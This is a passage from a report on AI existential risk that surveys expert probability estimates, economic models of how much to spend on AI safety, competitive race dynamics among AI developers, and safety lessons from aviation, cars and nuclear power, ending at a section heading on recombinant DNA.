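In late 2023, Katja Grace and co-authors surveyed a much broader group of people, those who had published at leading AI conferences. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) reports that 2,778 took part and that 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".

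In February 2026, attendees at an invitation-only summit on existential risk estimated the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The published results cover the 59 who agreed to share their answers.

| Survey | What respondents estimated | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically worse future from too little technical safety research | 20% | about 30% |
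| Bensinger, 2021 | A drastically worse future from AI not doing what its deployers intended | 30% | about 40% |
| Grace and co-authors, 2023 | Extinction or similar disempowerment caused by AI | 5% | 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100, from any cause | 25% | 34% |

The figures aren't directly comparable. One of Bensinger's respondents pointed out that a future "drastically less" valuable than it could have been might still be very good. The summit question also covered nuclear war and engineered pandemics.

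Bensinger told respondents to compare the actual future with one in which humanity had made an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand leading researchers work on safety for 200 years before human-level AI arrived. His question about too little research therefore measures roughly how much of the risk such an effort could remove. One respondent who accepted premise 2 answered 20% to this question and 90% to the one about AI defying its deployers, explaining that enough technical research was necessary but far from sufficient.

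People who think the risk is negligible rarely make a career of studying it, so Bensinger's sample was likely to be worried from the start. Those who replied may also differ from those who didn't. If the 73 people who didn't reply had all answered 5%, the mean for his question about research would have been about 14%, and if they had all answered 50%, it would have been about 42%. Bensinger had predicted in 2017 that at least 80% of safety researchers at five organisations would put a similar risk above 10%. Among the respondents he could match to those organisations, 58% did.

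The summit selected even more strongly for concern. The organisers invited leaders of the field, some of whom had read other attendees' essays before they answered. Nobody gave an estimate below 5%. One critic guessed that the people invited represented about 30% of the thinking on the subject.

The sample of conference authors has different weaknesses. Most of the researchers Grace and co-authors invited didn't take part, and those interested in AI risk may have been more willing to. Many conference authors have never studied the subject, and those who work for AI companies have a financial reason to believe AI is safe. The survey answers also varied widely, with the middle 90% running from 0% to 70%, and a minority of very high estimates pulled the mean to three times the median. Kauk put the same question to 241 language models and got a median answer of 10%, but those answers probably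 reflect what people had written.

*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) reports a survey emailed to 1,090 people, most of whom had published papers at the NeurIPS conference. Of these, 111 responded, about two-thirds of them academics. Field asked whether they agreed with various statements but did not ask for probabilities. Among respondents, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are generally overstated. At least a fifth must have agreed with both statements, which is consistent because a risk can be overstated and still deserve attention.

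Field also found that 63% of respondents had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. Those who knew more about it tended to be more concerned, and he suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research. But the correlation was weak, and worried people may be more likely to read about the subject. Most of the safety researchers in his sample came from the fellowship that funded the study. Respondents also read a short article, for most of them a warning about the dangers of technology, which barely changed their views.

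More discussion doesn't seem to lead experts to agree either. Koçak and colleagues describe an earlier project in which people with opposing views on AI risk spent months examining each other's arguments, but their views converged very little. In a forecasting tournament that Kauk cites, estimates of existential risk differed about tenfold between specialists and "superforecasters", people with strong records on shorter-term questions.

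Experts have a mixed record of predicting the intermediate steps. According to Mowshowitz, the safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected AI to speed up AI research by only 15% to 30% in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration. People known for worrying about AI had underestimated how fast it would improve. This is a reason to doubt their precision, but it doesn't suggest that they habitually exaggerate.

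The surveys are good evidence that concern about AI catastrophe isn't confined to a fringe, but they are poor evidence for any particular probability. Respondents have read many of the same arguments, so a thousand answers provide much less evidence than a thousand independent measurements would. Their estimates, like Carlsmith's, also account for the safety work they expect others to do, so if that work helps at all, the risk without it should be higher.

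In the survey by Grace and co-authors, at least half of the respondents put the risk of catastrophe at 5% or less. Even taken at face value, then, the survey doesn't show that most AI researchers expect catastrophe. Many people would consider a 5% chance of extinction intolerable, but a researcher who gives that estimate still thinks humanity will probably survive.

The summit attendees gave much higher estimates, but only 15% of them included technical AI safety research when asked to choose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. It ranked tenth out of fourteen, far below advocacy and policy. Attendees who wrote essays for the event broadly agreed that the field was short of talented people more than of funding.

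## What do economic models say about low safety spending?

Economists can take the probability of an AI catastrophe as given, calculate how much people should pay to reduce it, and ask whether competing companies would pay that much. They have no special way of finding out what that probability is.

*How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) estimates how much the United States should spend. Jones, a Stanford economist, starts with the COVID pandemic, when Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP to limit a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think AI will pose at least as large a risk over the next decade, so a similar sacrifice might be worthwhile.

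American regulators value a life at about $10 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per head. But spending is worthwhile only if it lowers the risk, so Jones needed a formula that relates spending to risk.

### How Jones calculates the right amount

He assumes a single danger that strikes, if it strikes at all, at the end of a period of about ten years. If each person spends an amount x on reducing it, the probability of extinction is

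δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αNx)

| Symbol | Meaning | Jones's main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| δ₀ | The baseline risk | 1% |
| φ | The share of that risk that money could ever remove | One half |
| N | The number of people who each spend x | Set to 1 for convenience |
| α | How fast spending removes the removable part | One year's GDP removes half of it |

With no spending, the last term equals φδ₀ and the risk is δ₀. With unlimited spending, that term falls to zero and the risk is (1 − φ)δ₀. Each dollar reduces the risk by less than the one before. Under Jones's main assumptions, spending a year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, and spending a second year's GDP would cut it to 0.625%.

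People should go on spending until another dollar would do them as much good if they consumed it. In symbols, they should stop when

u′(c) = −δ′(x) × β × V

Here u′(c) is the benefit of a little more consumption today, and −δ′(x) is the fall in risk from a little more spending. V is the value of the rest of a person's life, which β reduces slightly because it lies in the future.

Jones rearranges this condition to find s, the share of income that people should spend on safety:

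s ÷ (1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life

Effectiveness here means the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. Jones cautiously puts it at 0.01. He takes the risk to be 1%, and he values the rest of an average American's life at about 180 times a year's consumption, since $10 million is about 180 times $56,000. The rough answer is

0.01 × 1% × 180 = 1.8%

On these figures, Americans should spend about 1.8% of GDP on reducing the risk. Even 1% of GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Philanthropists expect to give $1.85 billion in 2026, less than a hundredth of that amount.

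The best yearly spending is much larger in the full model, because the effectiveness of spending is higher there than the cautious 0.01. The table shows it under Jones's main assumptions and when he changes one of them at a time.

| Assumption changed | Best spending, share of GDP per year | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| None | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Baseline risk is 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Baseline risk is 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
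| Money can remove only a fifth of the risk | 5.9% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable part | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable part | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| One future generation also counts | 29.5% | 0.56% |

In the first row, Americans spend nearly $5 trillion a year for ten years to lower the chance of extinction by a third of a percentage point. That is good value by the standards regulators use for road safety or clean air, because so many lives are at stake.

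The best safety budget is largest when safety work is moderately effective. It is 15.8% of GDP when spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk, and lower when the same spending would remove much less or much more. A low budget can therefore be right either because safety work hardly helps, so people should keep their money, or because it works so well that a smaller budget removes most of the removable risk.

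### When the right amount is zero

Nobody knows the true values, so Jones ran 10 million simulations that drew them at random. The baseline risk ranged from 0% to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0% to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65.1% of the simulations and zero in 33.1%.

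A simple rule shows roughly when zero is the right answer. Let ξ be the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove, T the number of years available, and W the value of the lives that removing all of it would save, measured in years of GDP. People should spend nothing if

ξ × T × W < 1

Jones puts W at 0.6 under his main assumptions. The rest of an average life is worth about 120 years of consumption by the time the danger arrives, so W = 120 × 1% × ½ = 0.6.

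| Case | ξ × T × W | Spend anything? |
|---|---|---|
| Main assumptions | 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3 | Yes |
| Spending is five times less effective | 0.1 × 10 × 0.6 = 0.6 | No |
| Money can remove only a tenth of the risk | 0.5 × 10 × 0.12 = 0.6 | No |
| Baseline risk is 0.1% | 0.5 × 10 × 0.06 = 0.3 | No |

If only the baseline risk changes, the full equation recommends spending nothing when that risk is below about 0.24%. So someone who accepts the whole model but thinks the baseline risk is 0.1% will want to spend nothing, while someone who thinks it is 1% will want to spend trillions. Jones chose the baseline risk with expert surveys in mind rather than deriving it. His model shows that people are spending far too little if the risk is real and money can reduce it, but it can't show that the risk is real.

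Jones's effectiveness estimate is also a guess, and possibly a pessimistic one. In his main case, spending $10 billion removes about 0.01% of the risk. A programme that removed 10% of the risk for the same money would be worth funding even if the baseline risk were tiny. Anyone who thinks a few good ideas could solve most of the problem should therefore reject Jones's results where optimal spending is zero, and also doubt that the work needs trillions of dollars.

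The formula also doesn't limit the spending to research. The 4% of GDP that Americans gave up during COVID was mostly lost output, and a government that slowed AI down would also be giving up income for safety. Today's safety organisations couldn't absorb $310 billion a year, so the calculation supports making a large sacrifice for safety more strongly than it supports a hundredfold increase in research budgets.

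### How much risk would the benefits justify?

Jones assumes that somebody will build advanced AI whatever the risk. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask whether anyone should build it, which is relevant to the stronger claim that progress in AI does harm on balance. ("p(doom)" is researchers' shorthand for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

In one economic model, a planner who cares about everyone's well-being chooses between two options. Without transformative AI, consumption grows at 1.75% a year forever. With it, consumption grows at 30% a year, but there is some chance that AI kills everyone at the start. The planner discounts future well-being by 3% a year.

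The answer depends mainly on θ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. If θ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, but if θ is above 1, well-being can't rise above a fixed limit, however much people consume.

| θ | Largest one-off risk of extinction the planner would accept |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | Any risk short of certainty |
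| 1 | 45% |
| 1.5 | 0.28% |
| 2 | 0.001% |

Growiec and Prettner prefer 1.5, which fits most studies of how individuals treat risk. At that value, the gain from explosive growth is worth only 0.28% of what extinction would destroy. Almost everyone who worries about AI, and many who don't, would put the risk of extinction above 0.28%, so progress would do more harm than good unless safety work greatly reduced that risk.

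The acceptable risk of 0.28% depends heavily on the level of consumption at which life would be worth no more than death. The results are consistent with today's consumption being about 47,000 times that level. People would then already have 99.5% of the well-being that unlimited wealth could give them, so AI could add almost nothing. If the level were instead a fiftieth of today's consumption, the same formula with the same θ would give an acceptable risk of about 9%, and neither threshold is obviously right.

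The comparison also leaves out the possibility that AI lengthens lives. In earlier work, Jones found that fairly large risks can be worth taking if AI reduces mortality. Growiec and Prettner agree that fewer deaths from other causes would strengthen the case for taking the risk, but they point out that AI could also make such deaths more likely, for example by helping someone design a pathogen.

Growiec and Prettner then assume that nobody can stop AI and calculate how much consumption the planner would give up to eliminate the danger. Even at θ = 1, the case in their calculations where the planner values extra wealth most, the planner would give up 87.5% of all consumption every year to avoid a 10% chance of immediate extinction. To avoid a 1% chance of immediate extinction and a 1% chance of a delayed one, the planner would give up at least 10%. Growiec and Prettner call the present underinvestment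 "colossal". But these sums would buy a guarantee of safety, which no research programme offers. Unlike Jones, they have no formula for what a given amount of research achieves, so they can estimate what safety is worth but not how much of it money can buy.

### Can faster progress lower the total risk?

Both models treat a world without advanced AI as safe, but such a world would still have nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) argue that technological stagnation is also dangerous, and that faster progress may make humanity safer in the long run.

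Suppose the world has to pass through a stage of technology that carries a 0.1% risk of catastrophe every year. If that takes 100 years, the total risk is 9.5%. If progress is twice as fast and it takes 50 years, the total is 4.9%. If the world stays at this stage forever, catastrophe is eventually certain.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this state risk, because it comes from being at a certain level of technology. Transition risk comes from moving to the next level, as when scientists run an experiment that might go disastrously wrong. If each experiment has a fixed chance of disaster, faster progress brings the experiments forward without changing the total risk. But haste may make them more dangerous. If doubling the speed tripled the yearly risk in the example to 0.3%, the total over 50 years would be about 14%. In a passage from their revised paper, quoted in the newsletter 2PM's *Strategy*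 (2026), Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept this point but add that the safest speed is still above zero as long as there is any state risk. They also say in the revision (2025) that the safest speed may easily be high.

Growth could also lower risk by making people richer. Richer societies have more to lose and fewer urgent uses for their money, so they can better afford safety. Risk may then rise at first and fall later, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) finds this pattern consistent with some of the data, such as the sharp rise in research on alternative energy. If it holds for AI, premise 4 is too pessimistic, because societies will correct the shortfall as they grow richer. But the correction may come too late, since incomes take 35 years to double at 2% growth and the leading developers think they may soon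 automate AI research.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that the argument for speed applies only if everything that affects the risk speeds up together. In one of their examples, safety measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology accelerates, and the chance of long-term survival drops to zero. People who complain about low safety spending are worried about this kind of imbalance. The paper is therefore a good reply to anyone who wants to halt technology in general, but it does not support speeding up AI capabilities alone.

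It also assumes that somebody chooses the best policy for everyone. In an online discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2020 draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, the researcher Carl Shulman objected that the draft treats decisions about existential risk as if the whole world made them together. In reality, rival companies and countries make these decisions.

### Finding more compute inside one developer

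Gan asks where a single developer could find more compute for safety research. The imaginary developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Gan assumes that it takes 18 months to get from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms the best human experts, and that the chance of people losing control of AI along the way is 75%. Gan took the 75% from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and also tried 25%.

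Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger by the same proportion. Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute, because staff learn from the models they have already released. The other half grows with the square root of the compute devoted to safety. Compared with a safety share of 5%, the speed of learning is

0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Tripling safety's share of compute to 15% makes learning only 37% faster. Holding the share constant at 14.8%, with the extra compute taken from customers, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 57.7%.

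Spending the compute early works better. In the best schedule Gan found, safety gets more than a third of all compute at the start and is back to 5% halfway through the advance. Knowledge gained early protects against everything that comes later, and customers lose less at the start, when compute is scarcer and the models are weaker. This schedule lowers the chance of catastrophe to 51%, and from 25% to 14% in the milder scenario. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service.

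These results assume that premise 3 is true. Gan set the productivity of safety research by judgement, choosing a value at which a 12-month pause would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. If safety research were less productive, the same compute would lower the risk by less.

Letting the developer cut compute for capability research as well as customer service improved the best outcome by less than one percentage point. So a developer could make a large safety effort without falling behind its rivals in capability, though it would lose some revenue. Slowing capability research mattered much more when the developer gave up six times as much compute. In Gan's main case, the best plan then reduced the risk to 21%, compared with 30% if the developer cut only customer service.

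In the model, a regulator chooses how to divide the compute. A developer making the same choice also has to consider profits and rivals.

### Why rivals may cut corners

A developer that invents and publishes a better safety method pays the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. A lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026) gives this as a reason to expect both markets and governments to spend too little on preventing extinction. Most of those who would benefit live in other countries or haven't been born.

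In a race, the value of arriving first can also weaken the incentive to be safe. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), a companion to Gan's paper, gives this as the lesson of a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Two equally able developers compete for a prize worth 100 points, and each can be careful or hasty. A careful winner's AI causes a catastrophe 10% of the time, and a hasty winner's AI does so 30% of the time. Neither developer gets anything after a catastrophe. Developers that make the same choice are equally likely to win, but a hasty developer beats a careful one 90% of the time.

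| What a developer can expect | Rival is careful | Rival is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| Losing is worth nothing: careful | 45 | 9 |
| Losing is worth nothing: hasty | 63 | 35 |
| Losing to a safe winner is worth 80: careful | 81 | 59.4 |
| Losing to a safe winner is worth 80: hasty | 70.2 | 63 |

If the loser gets nothing, each developer expects more points from rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and expect 35 points each, with a 30% risk of catastrophe. If both had been careful, they would have expected 45 points each, with a 10% risk. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is how Jones described the AI industry to Gilson. Jones imagined each company reasoning that the race will go on without it and that it might be safer than its competitors.

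The lower half of the table describes developers who don't much mind losing, as long as the winner's AI is safe. Each prefers to be careful if the other is, but still prefers to rush if the other rushes. The outcome therefore depends on whether they trust each other to be careful. A developer that thinks its rival is reckless, or a government that thinks another country is hostile, will rush even if it would prefer that both sides be careful.

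More money for safety doesn't necessarily make AI safer. Jensen and co-authors studied the effects of compute prices and safety subsidies in a 2023 model of what they called the safety tax, in which racing developers buy compute and divide it between safety and performance. Suppose a developer spends $10 million on safety and $90 million on performance, and a donor then offers $10 million for safety. The developer could accept the gift, move its own $10 million to performance, and end up no safer and somewhat faster. Higher compute prices could help if capability research depends more on compute than safety research does, as Anthropic says, but developers might respond by cutting safety first.

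*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Bueno de Mesquita et al., 2026) shows that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts more of those resources from safety to speed.

### When self-interested companies would slow down

Some of the newest work is more hopeful. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would voluntarily slow down. At every moment, each firm chooses a speed between zero and a maximum. The level of capability that society can handle safely rises at a steady rate that the firms can't change. The further the leading firm is above that level, the greater the danger to both.

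Two equally advanced firms will both pause if they are slightly above the safe level, and race if they are far above it. Suppose the safe level rises by one unit a month. Firms three units above it would have to wait three months for safety to catch up, which may be worth the lost profit. Firms 30 units above it would have to wait two and a half years, and may prefer to accept the risk.

Faster progress in safety makes companies more willing to wait, so early safety research can slow capability research as well as make AI safer. Jones's formula doesn't include this slowing effect. Even if safety advances almost as fast as the firms can advance capabilities, they may still race simply because each expects the other to. Pausing is also harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do.

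The model suggests that companies will slow down if they believe the danger is serious and close. If they believe the risk is low, they will keep racing, whether or not they are right. A company that doubts premise 2 will see no reason to wait, and its rivals will be under pressure to keep up even if that company is wrong.

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) points to another source of pressure. Researchers paired people and had them choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. Falling behind led people to choose the unsafe option. Volunteers in a game may behave differently from chief executives, but the result suggests that even a careful leading company can't make a race safe if the company in second place is desperate.

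In *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), 1,386 employees of leading AI companies also said that each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over the next five years, and they will have to earn a return on it.

### The race to the top

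Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, thinks competition can also make companies safer. He calls this the "Race to the Top" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). A responsible company publishes its safety methods so that others can copy them, and its good practices attract talented staff, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. When recruits tell him they chose Anthropic for one of its practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice after hearing this a few times.

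In the invented race, this amounts to a bonus for being careful. If better recruits, loyal customers and good publicity were worth 30 points, a developer would do better by being careful whatever its rival did, scoring 75 points rather than 63 in one case and 39 rather than 35 in the other. If they were worth 10 points, it would still do better by being hasty in both cases. Amodei's account makes it plausible that the bonus exists, but he doesn't measure its size and he benefits if people believe the account. The bonus should work best for practices that outsiders can see and that cost little to copy. A recruit can find out whether a company publishes its risk reports more easily than whether it gives safety enough compute.

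Amodei admits that the strategy has a tension, because a company has more influence over others when it is in the lead, but staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objects that a company's moral concerns and its self-interest can't be made to match, and noted in September that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock-market listing. Karpf adds that banking regulators are effective because they can impose serious penalties, which outside monitors invited by a company can't do.

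There are signs that other companies would like to slow down together. *'All Together Now' in AI* (Parekh 2026) reports that within a day of Amodei's first call for a slower pace that month, the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind had publicly agreed. The head of Nvidia, which sells the chips, had disagreed two days earlier. One would expect companies in the lower half of the table to express such agreement, but they can do so without slowing down.

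At the end of November, Anthropic took two steps that did require a sacrifice. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that the company delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic also promised not to use a new frontier model for research on improving later models until 14 days after its training ends. Its shares rose by about 8% in early trading on the news. Investors may value caution, as the race to the top requires, or they may have concluded that the measures would hardly slow the company.

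The AI Futures Project's estimates support the second explanation. Lifland (2026) says in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that, in the group's model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

The 14-day wait would do more if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid progress. Lifland expects it to delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and AI that can do nearly all office work by about four weeks. Gould and Bostock (2026) used the same group's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days, and a 60-day wait, the shortest Amodei wants the law to require, by 126 days.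 During the wait, researchers would carry on with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Lifland's estimates and Gould and Bostock's come from the same model, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation.

Amodei has argued that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. But by these estimates, the legal waiting period he proposes would gain about a third of a year. The AI Futures Project thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, and probably an agreement with China. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the offer to slowing from 90 kilometres an hour to 85 while driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

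Anthropic could be sincere despite the small numbers. A company that stopped for a year while its rivals kept going would lose its lead and might not make the world much safer, which is the problem the race models describe. A law would change the incentives, because each developer would know that its domestic rivals had to wait too. Amodei has asked for one, but Mills reports that President Trump has repeatedly said he won't slow AI down. Trump and others expect the threat of lawsuits and prosecution to keep companies careful, but that threat is a weak deterrent when a catastrophe would cost far more than the company is worth.

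## What do other technologies show about safety investment and harm?

Premise 4 is that nobody will correct the shortfall in safety work in time. Optimists answer that people have corrected such shortfalls before. In remarks quoted in *Yann LeCun on AGI and AI Safety*, LeCun, the AI researcher who expects AI assistants to protect people from hostile AI, likens worrying about superhuman AI today to worrying about turbojet safety in 1920. He expects engineers to make AI safe by "iterative refinement", as they did with cars and airliners. He says mistakes may hurt some people but won't wipe out humanity.

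### Jet airliners

LeCun repeated the comparison in TIME's interview *Yann LeCun*. He said nobody in 1960 would have built the first transatlantic jet, put a thousand people in it without testing it and hoped it didn't blow up. He argued that airliners became very safe through decades of careful engineering. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error.

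The risk of dying on a flight fell from 1 in 350,000 boardings in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22, according to MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer*, which describes work by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) counts 645 fatal accidents since 1959, only 31 of them in the last ten years.

The cause of the improvement is harder to establish. Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* (2026) credits regulation, training, safety culture and technology. It divides jets into four generations, which had 2.45, 1.11, 0.14 and 0.04 fatal accidents per million flights, from first to fourth. That is a 61-fold fall, but the first figure dates from around 1981 and the last from 2025, and training and regulation improved in between. Compared over the same ten years, the third and fourth generations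 differ only 3.5-fold.

Some safety features have a clearer effect because they target one kind of accident. Third-generation jets added better navigation displays and terrain warnings, and their rate of fatal crashes in which a plane under control hit terrain was 87% lower than the second generation's. Fourth-generation jets have software that stops pilots from exceeding the aircraft's limits, and their rate of loss-of-control accidents was 91% lower than the third generation's.

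But good aircraft aren't enough. Barnett found that passengers in the least safe group of countries were 36.5 times as likely to die per boarding as those in the safest group. Airlines everywhere buy from the same few manufacturers, so much of that gap probably comes from maintenance, training and regulation. These studies didn't measure how much each cause contributed or how much safety a given amount of money bought. Airlines and their passengers paid for most of the safety measures, and governments paid for regulators and accident investigators.

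Both manufacturers' statistics begin in the late 1950s, so they leave out the early years of the first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet. Two Comets broke up in flight in 1954, killing everyone on board. Investigators put a whole fuselage in a water tank and pressurised it repeatedly until it cracked, which showed that the metal had fatigued. De Havilland had tested for fatigue before selling the aircraft, but it missed the fault because it had first overloaded its test section to check its strength, which happened to make the metal last longer than it did in service.

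The aviation industry still depends on learning from accident investigations. AVweb's *IATA Reports Lower Accident Rate, Higher Fatalities In 2025* describes airlines' concern that delays in these investigations are holding back further safety improvements.

### Cars

In 1966, when more than 50,000 people died on American roads, Congress passed the first national safety laws for cars. The Federal Highway Administration's *Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities, 1900–2024* (2026) lists traffic deaths before and after these laws.

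| Year | Deaths | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|
| 1923 | 17,870 | 21.02 |
| 1956 | 37,965 | 6.05 |
| 1966 | 50,894 | 5.50 |
| 1976 | 45,523 | 3.25 |
| 2024 | 39,254 | 1.19 |

Both opponents and supporters of regulation can cite the death rate. It had already fallen by 74% before the laws, but it had been rising for five years when Congress acted, and it has fallen by another 78% since.

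The size of the laws' effect depends on what would have happened without them. If the death rate had kept falling at its average pace since 1923, it would have been about 4.0 in 1976, and the actual rate was 19% lower. If it had fallen as slowly as in the decade before the laws, it would have been 5.0, and the actual rate was 35% lower. Both gaps also include the effects of other changes. The rate fell by 14% in 1974, when fuel was scarce and Congress imposed a national speed limit of 55 miles an hour.

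In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), the economist Sam Peltzman argued that car safety laws had left the number of drivers killed about the same. He found signs that drivers took more risks once their cars protected them better, and concluded that accidents had become less harmful but more common. In a later interview, *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up*, he called the study "a primitive piece of work" but stood by the idea that drivers respond to safer cars by taking more risks. Economists still dispute the size of this offsetting effect.

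Early retests cast doubt on Peltzman's strong conclusion. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found that drivers took some extra risks, but that the effect was much smaller than the engineering gains. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated his model with richer data and found little or no offsetting. Yet Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) noted that most tests had found some offsetting, and their own work suggested that riskier driving had cancelled the benefit of early airbags and antilock brakes.

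Seat belts show why the question is hard to answer. Maheshri and Winston (2026), in *Methodological Shortcomings and Opportunities in Automobile Safety Research*, report that belts reduce deaths by 40% to 60% according to studies of crashes, but by about 10% according to studies of whole states. Crash studies leave out trips without crashes, so they can't show whether belts change how often people crash. A belt that halved the chance of dying in a crash would reduce deaths by only 10% if it led drivers to have 80% more crashes. An increase that large is hard to believe, and Maheshri and Winston acknowledge that the studies don't all measure the same thing.

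They prefer the lower figure, partly because seat belt use rose from about 70% to 92% between 2000 and 2023 while deaths fell by only about 2%. But Americans drove 18% more miles in 2023 than in 2000, so deaths per mile fell by about 18%. The small drop in total deaths is therefore weak evidence that seat belts have a small effect.

The safety equipment cost car buyers just over $1 trillion in higher prices and extra fuel from 1968 to 2019, according to estimates in *Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024), a report for the US road safety agency, NHTSA. The report attributes 56% of this cost to the rules and the rest to equipment that manufacturers fitted voluntarily, and it values the benefits at $17.3 trillion. NHTSA was judging its own rules, but even if it overstated the benefits fourfold, they would still be about four times the cost.

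Better vehicles explain only part of the fall in the traffic death rate. According to NHTSA's *How Vehicle Safety Has Improved Over Decades*, the average vehicle on the road in 2012 carried a 56% lower risk of death for its occupants than one in the late 1950s. That alone would have cut the death rate by a factor of 2.3. The actual rate fell by a factor of 4.7 between 1958 and 2012, so better roads, less drunk driving, faster medical care and other changes must have roughly halved it again.

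### Nuclear power

American regulators funded research on reactor accidents long before a commercial reactor had a serious one. Much of that research concerned sudden breaks in large pipes. On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania instead lost its cooling water through a small valve that had stuck open. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and about half the core melted. The containment building held, and little radioactivity escaped.

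Eighteen months before the accident at Three Mile Island, a valve of the same kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency water. The reactor was running at low power and was not seriously damaged. Nobody clearly warned the operators at Three Mile Island.

According to a 1986 National Academies review, the accident was the main reason the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) shifted its research from large pipe breaks to more complex accidents and to what happens when a core melts. The share of NRC research contracts going to Idaho, where the government had run a large test programme on loss of cooling water, fell from 39% in 1981 to less than 18% in 1986.

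But the NRC's spending did not keep rising. For 1986 it requested $429 million, less than the year before, with the cuts mainly in research and reactor regulation. *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Says Budget Cuts Endanger Its Research*, an article in the activist newsletter Rachel's Hazardous Waste News, cited the NRC's executive director and put the agency's actual budget at $401 million, about a quarter of it for research. It reported research cuts of $81.6 million over four years. The National Academies also found that the NRC's research office had been losing expertise, apparently faster after a merger in 1981.

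Taxpayers funded the NRC's research. Electricity companies refitted their plants and retrained their operators, largely at their customers' expense, so the research budget is a poor guide to the total effort.

No American commercial reactor has melted down since Three Mile Island, but this is weak evidence that reactors became safer, because a single accident is a poor guide to the earlier risk. American reactors had run for roughly 500 reactor-years before the accident (one reactor-year is one reactor running for a year), and they have run for more than 4,000 since. If the true risk had stayed at 1 in 500 per reactor-year, the chance of no meltdown in 4,000 reactor-years would be about 1 in 3,000. But if the risk was 1 in 5,000 all along, there was a 10% chance of a meltdown in the first 500 reactor-years and a 45% chance of none in the next 4,000. The record might therefore reflect luck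 rather than a fall in risk.

The absence of another meltdown also doesn't show that regulators fixed every known fault. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1999), a report by the watchdog group POGO, accused the NRC of letting significant safety problems go unrepaired for years. Whatever American operators learned also did not prevent meltdowns abroad, at Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011.

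### Recombinant DNA

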